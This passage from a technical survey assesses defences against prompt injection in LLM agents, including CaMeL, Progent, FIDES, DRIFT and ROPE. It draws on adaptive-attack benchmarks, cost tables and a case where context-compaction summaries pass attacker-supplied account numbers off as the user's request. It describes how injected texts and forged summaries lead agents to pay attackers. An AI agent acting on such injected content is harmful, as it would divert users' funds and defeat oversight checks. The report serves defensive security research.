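A cap on each run limits the loss from that run. If an attacker can start $R$ runs with a budget of $B$ each, the possible loss is $R \times B$. For example, a thousand emails that each start a run and use up its $0.10 budget would cost $100. A daily limit for the whole company caps the total loss per day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers, companies, developers and users, in that order, each set limits. Under their proposal, the tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set by someone earlier in the order.

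Every cap also lets an attacker block work by using it up, and exhausting the company's daily limit stops the assistant for everyone. Separate budgets can contain this. Docker's software, for example, supports named budgets for individual agents, so a company could give a small budget to an agent that reads outside documents and keep the rest of the money out of its reach.

Stopping an agent at a limit can cause mistakes. In Anthropic's software, a run that reaches its turn limit ends with an error and no final response. If the office assistant stops this way after calling `pay_invoice` but before sending the confirmation, the employee may assume that the payment failed and start again. The host should report which actions the agent has already taken, and the employee should check the bank's record before trying again.

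The assistant can stay within all of these limits and still make a harmful call. A payment to a stranger can be its third tool call, under a cap of 15, and the tokens used may cost less than a cent. A $0.10 limit on model use does not restrict how much `pay_invoice` can transfer, so the company needs a separate limit on payments and a check on who receives them.

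## How the designs hold up against adaptive attackers, and what they cost

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all brought attack success on AgentDojo close to zero, but mostly against attacks that predated the defences. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had earlier shown attack success rates just as low. Whether the newer designs are better depends on how well they withstand an attacker who can try again, and on how much useful work the agent can still do.

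### What a zero on a fixed benchmark supports

If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks provide 389 test cases, so a defence with no failures on them probably has a true failure rate below 0.8%. But this limit applies only to attacks like those tested. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences. PIGuard stopped all 389 standard attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded when an attacking program could revise its texts.

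An attack success rate of zero can also be due to the model rather than the defence. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack succeeded against any configuration on a selection of existing test cases, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL. Good results on familiar attacks are also weak evidence of resistance to a persistent attacker. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), Wang, Yin and colleagues built an automated attacker that made about ten attempts per case. It succeeded in 40.0% of 30 AgentDojo cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 53.3% against GPT-5.1.

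| Evidence | What it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No successes with fixed attacks | These attacks rarely work on this model | Somebody writes a different attack |
| No successes against an attacker who adapts | Attacks of this kind are hard to find with this much effort | The attacker has more attempts, skill or knowledge |
| A proof about the design | No text can break the stated rule | The rule, a label or the code is wrong, or the harm lies outside the rule |

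In adaptive tests so far, checks in ordinary code have held up better than defences that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. When the application's code checked the model's answers, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, keeping a known secret out of an answer is simpler than deciding whether a payment is legitimate.

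### The June 2026 test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues set out a procedure for adaptive tests of defences that sit outside the model, but applied it only to Progent. They took their figures for CaMeL and FIDES from those systems' own papers.

The attacker knew how Progent works and aimed its text at both the agent and the language model that updates Progent's policy. Both ran on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average attack success over three runs.

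| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Overall, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. The researchers think that wording meant to reassure the policy writer was also less persuasive to the agent, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They wrote the attack by hand and used only eight user tasks from each group. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the attacks failed there even without it.

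The study does not trace the cause of each remaining successful attack. Progent's fixed code refuses every call that the policy does not allow, so unless that code has a bug, each of these attacks must have used a call that the policy allowed. A tighter policy would have stopped some of them. Others may have needed the same tool and the same kind of argument as the user's task, and Progent cannot distinguish those calls from the ones the task needs because it does not track where values come from.

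The policies were probably too strict as well as too loose. With Progent on, the share of Slack tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. A stronger model might write better policies, but it would not add the missing information about origins.

### AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using tasks from AgentDojo and, for two of the models, AgentDyn. Their attacker does not know which defence it faces or what the user has asked for. It learns only how many times an attack text succeeded, and a language model uses that count to revise the text over six rounds. The attacker therefore adapts to the defence, but with less information than adaptive attackers usually have.

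These are the attack success rates on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plan made in advance, plus a model that removes instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments | 8.2% | 7.7% |
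| ROPE | Checks where sensitive arguments came from | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Program written in advance, plus checks on origins | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDojo sometimes scores below the standard attack because the researchers required it to produce a new text, even if an existing one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better. For Progent and DRIFT, the attacker practised against a version with a different helper model, so the true rates could be higher. Several of the researchers also helped develop ROPE or DRIFT, so an independent repeat would be useful.

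The filters failed because they look for text that reads like an instruction, and a false account number doesn't have to read like one. DRIFT shares this weakness to a lesser extent because it uses a model to select what to remove. CaMeL and ROPE ignore wording, so Ma and colleagues expect them to resist rephrased attacks whenever their policies are correct. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE stopped every banking attack but let through 11.4% of the Slack attacks, which suggests that its Slack policy has gaps.

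CaMeL stopped every banking and Slack attack with all five models. Its only failures were in the travel tasks, where up to 5.0% of attacks succeeded. AgentDojo had previously counted a quoted hotel review as a successful attack on CaMeL, and some of these failures may be similar.

Attacks also worked better when users let outside text decide more of the task. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything and 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, though there were only 24 cases of the second kind. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the success rate was at most 11% for every kind of request. For Progent and DRIFT, this is partly because they often allowed only read-only tools when the request was vague, which also stopped the agent from doing what the user wanted.

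### Corrupted values in permitted actions

AutoDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something extra. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt a task the agent is already doing. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item, using the order record to set the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false reason for paying $1,074.99. The agent should issue a refund either way, so a rule that permits refunds does not prevent the overpayment.

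The researchers wrote 90 such cases and ran them on five models, the newest of which were Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent made little difference to the attacks and prevented a fifth of the legitimate work. When the researchers followed individual runs on two of the models, Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 corrupted calls that the agents proposed. Its rules on arguments blocked all 8, and its list of permitted tools blocked none. CaMeL's low rate of successful attacks is hard to interpret because an agent that finishes 13% of its tasks seldom gets as far as issuing a refund. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies and labels for this benchmark, so a different set might have let the agent finish more tasks.

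The example also shows that a simple label can be too coarse even when it records the origin correctly. The buyer is the right source for why they want a refund but not for the amount, so a single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" on the buyer's message cannot specify which parts the agent should believe. Similarly, in the office assistant's case, a supplier may set its own prices but should not be able to replace the account number in the company's records by sending an email.

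Labels can also be wrong from the start, for example when a user pastes outside text into a request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes screening requests before the planner reads them, which would make that part of the defence depend on detection. None of these checks on actions prevents an injection from producing a misleading summary that a person then acts on.

### When a summary takes the user's place

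*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) found that when a host replaces older context with a summary, known as compaction, an attacker's data can end up looking like the user's request.

The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and in every one the host inserted the summary as a user message. This matters for systems like Progent, which decide what to allow by reading the user's request. Progent normally writes its main policy once per session, and with that setting agents completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks. When it wrote a new policy for each request, they completed 41. But after compaction, the latest user message is the summary, which can contain text from anyone whose documents the agent has read.

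In the main test, a user gives an agent the landlord's account number and asks it what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, contains a different account number. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent.

- When Progent's policy came from the user's own words, it never allowed payment to the attacker's account.
- When the policy came from the summary, it allowed that payment in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With GPT-5.5 writing the policy, the rate was 59%.
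- An agent using GPT-5.4-mini completed the payment to the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions under policies based on the summary.

Progent is not part of Claude Code or Codex, so the researchers generated these policies separately, using the two products' compaction instructions. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if a company added Progent to such a host, not that either product makes these payments. Progent's code enforced its policy correctly throughout. The failure arose in the integration, where the policy writer received the wrong text as the user's request.

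#### Why better summaries are not enough

The models that wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, were good at recognising injected instructions. They flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it after an injected instruction, but they rarely flagged an account number that appeared as ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system allows an account number when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker did. If the system has only the text to go on, then

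$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side measures how different the texts from the two sources are, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the difference is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem covers messages that look exactly the same, and this result extends it to messages that differ slightly.

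#### Keeping the user's words separate

The researchers' remedy gives the agent and Progent's policy writer different inputs. The host marks each user message with a secret-key code when it arrives, and copies those messages word for word during compaction. Before Progent writes a policy, the host checks that no message is missing, altered or out of order, and passes only those messages to the policy writer. If the check fails, the agent may not call any tools. An attacker may therefore be able to stop the agent but cannot influence the policy Progent writes from the request.

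In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions without this protection, 7 attacks succeeded after compaction and the agent completed 9 tasks. With the protection, and with the summary presented to the agent as a tool return, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. Moving the summary into a tool return without the new check did almost as well in this test, with no successful attacks and 18 completed tasks. But it also hid the user's earlier messages from the policy writer, and in the rent example the resulting policy allowed payment to any account.

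CaMeL was less exposed to the problem because it attaches permissions to individual values, but 3 of 36 banking attacks still succeeded after compaction. In October 2026, OpenAI also changed Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews actions with side effects, to treat the summary as the assistant's words. When the researchers altered a saved summary to include a false request from the user, the earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the later version approved none.

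### What the protection costs

A fair comparison of the designs' usefulness requires the same tasks and the same model. Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo results allow such a comparison for five models. The table gives the share of 57 tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 89.5% | 70.2% |
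| Progent | 63.2% | 73.7% | 57.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 50.9% | 66.7% | 59.6% | 45.6% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 52.6% | 28.1% | 38.6% | 40.4% |

With Progent, the two GPT models each lost 3.5 points, or two tasks, which could be chance. With CaMeL, models lost between 25 and 51 points, which is too much to be chance. The largest loss was on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the model that did best without a defence, so a stronger model does not necessarily make up for CaMeL's restrictions.

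Whether a loss of this size is worthwhile depends heavily on how common attacks are. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL cut AutoDojo's success rate from 8.7% to 1.8%, but also cut the share of tasks completed by 24.6 percentage points. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack. Over 100,000 runs, CaMeL would prevent about 0.7 successful attacks and leave about 24,600 more tasks unfinished, which is more than 35,000 unfinished tasks for each attack prevented. If one run in 100 contained an attack, the ratio would fall to about 360 to one. That could be reasonable for an agent that makes large bank transfers, but not for one that sorts email.

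#### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Defences reduce task completion more when an agent has to read something before it can know what to do. AgentDyn contains more tasks of this kind than AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Progent had only slightly reduced the same model's completion rate on AgentDojo, so a good result there may not carry over to more open-ended tasks.

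ROPE, which does not need a plan in advance, did much better, completing 43.3%. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the share completed from 36.7% to 25.0%.

Even a short request can create this difficulty. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The agent cannot do this unless the email affects its actions. In their view, the deepest open problem in this area is that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks an agent can do safely.

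#### Policies, model calls and approvals

Somebody also has to write the rules. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. They report that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks with any model in an earlier evaluation by AgentDyn's developers. A company would similarly have to write rules for each new tool and revise them when a tool changed.

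The checks themselves take little time. The one Fei and colleagues added takes less than half a millisecond per request. The overhead comes from extra model calls, which nearly tripled CaMeL's token use. Progent made about 15 times as many calls per task on Qwen2.5-7B.

A company can recover some of the lost tasks by asking a person to approve calls that the rules would block, but this gives employees more work and brings back approval fatigue.

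### Adoption in products

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar concluded that no mainstream agent had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. The article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, and says that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use.

That description is now incomplete. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. This brings information-flow control into a released product, but it does not contradict McKerchar's narrower claim, because FIDES is a different system from CaMeL. Since Agent Framework is a toolkit, the release also does not show how many finished agents use FIDES.

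Microsoft's *Information flow control* also describes prototypes built on GitHub Copilot CLI and MCP, though the version of Copilot CLI that people install may not have these protections. Smaller vendors have shown interest too. Sequrity AI's *Single vs Dual LLM* documents an agent design based on CaMeL, with a separate planner and reader. C1's *Splitting AI agents to contain prompt injection* describes dividing work among isolated agents, and the company writes that it is following CaMeL closely.

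McKerchar's claim may still be true of the five agents named, but the article appears to predate Microsoft's May release, and any of the agents could have changed since. The makers of Claude Code and Copilot do offer sandboxes and network restrictions, but these are less demanding measures that do not separate untrusted text from the model that acts. According to Microsoft's documentation for FIDES, most agents in production rely on either a defensive prompt or a hand-made allow-list.

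### Whether general-purpose agents can accept these limits

McKerchar argues that people most want agents that read private data, take in outside information and act on both. Pilot projects fail when restrictions leave an agent unable to do anything useful, so McKerchar recommends controls that companies can add around existing agents, such as isolated credentials and approval for irreversible actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a compatible recommendation in their research, which is to build agents for specific applications.

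Coding agents are especially hard to protect. The agents in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) do everything through a single tool that runs shell commands, from reading a file to contacting a server. A rule that allows or forbids that tool would be useless, and a rule about its arguments has to interpret almost any program. In the researchers' tests, stricter instructions in the prompt cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, and their effect on usefulness varied between models. Such instructions work only if the model follows them, so they cannot replace a rule that the host enforces.

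Microsoft argues that information-flow control can give agents more freedom. If the host can establish that only trusted data led to an action, it can run the action without approval and require approval only for actions that outside text has influenced. The office assistant could then use the company's own records to pay a known supplier without approval, even if it had strangers' emails stored elsewhere. A host that did not track origins would have to require approval for every payment or trust the model with all of them.

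The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different restrictions. Systems that settle the permitted actions early do poorly on AgentDyn. ROPE, which lets the agent choose its actions and checks only the sensitive values, does much better. ROPE's approach could suit an assistant with a few dangerous tools and reliable records to check against. It offers less to an agent that must find a new supplier on the web and pay it, because the account number has to come from a source the company does not yet trust.
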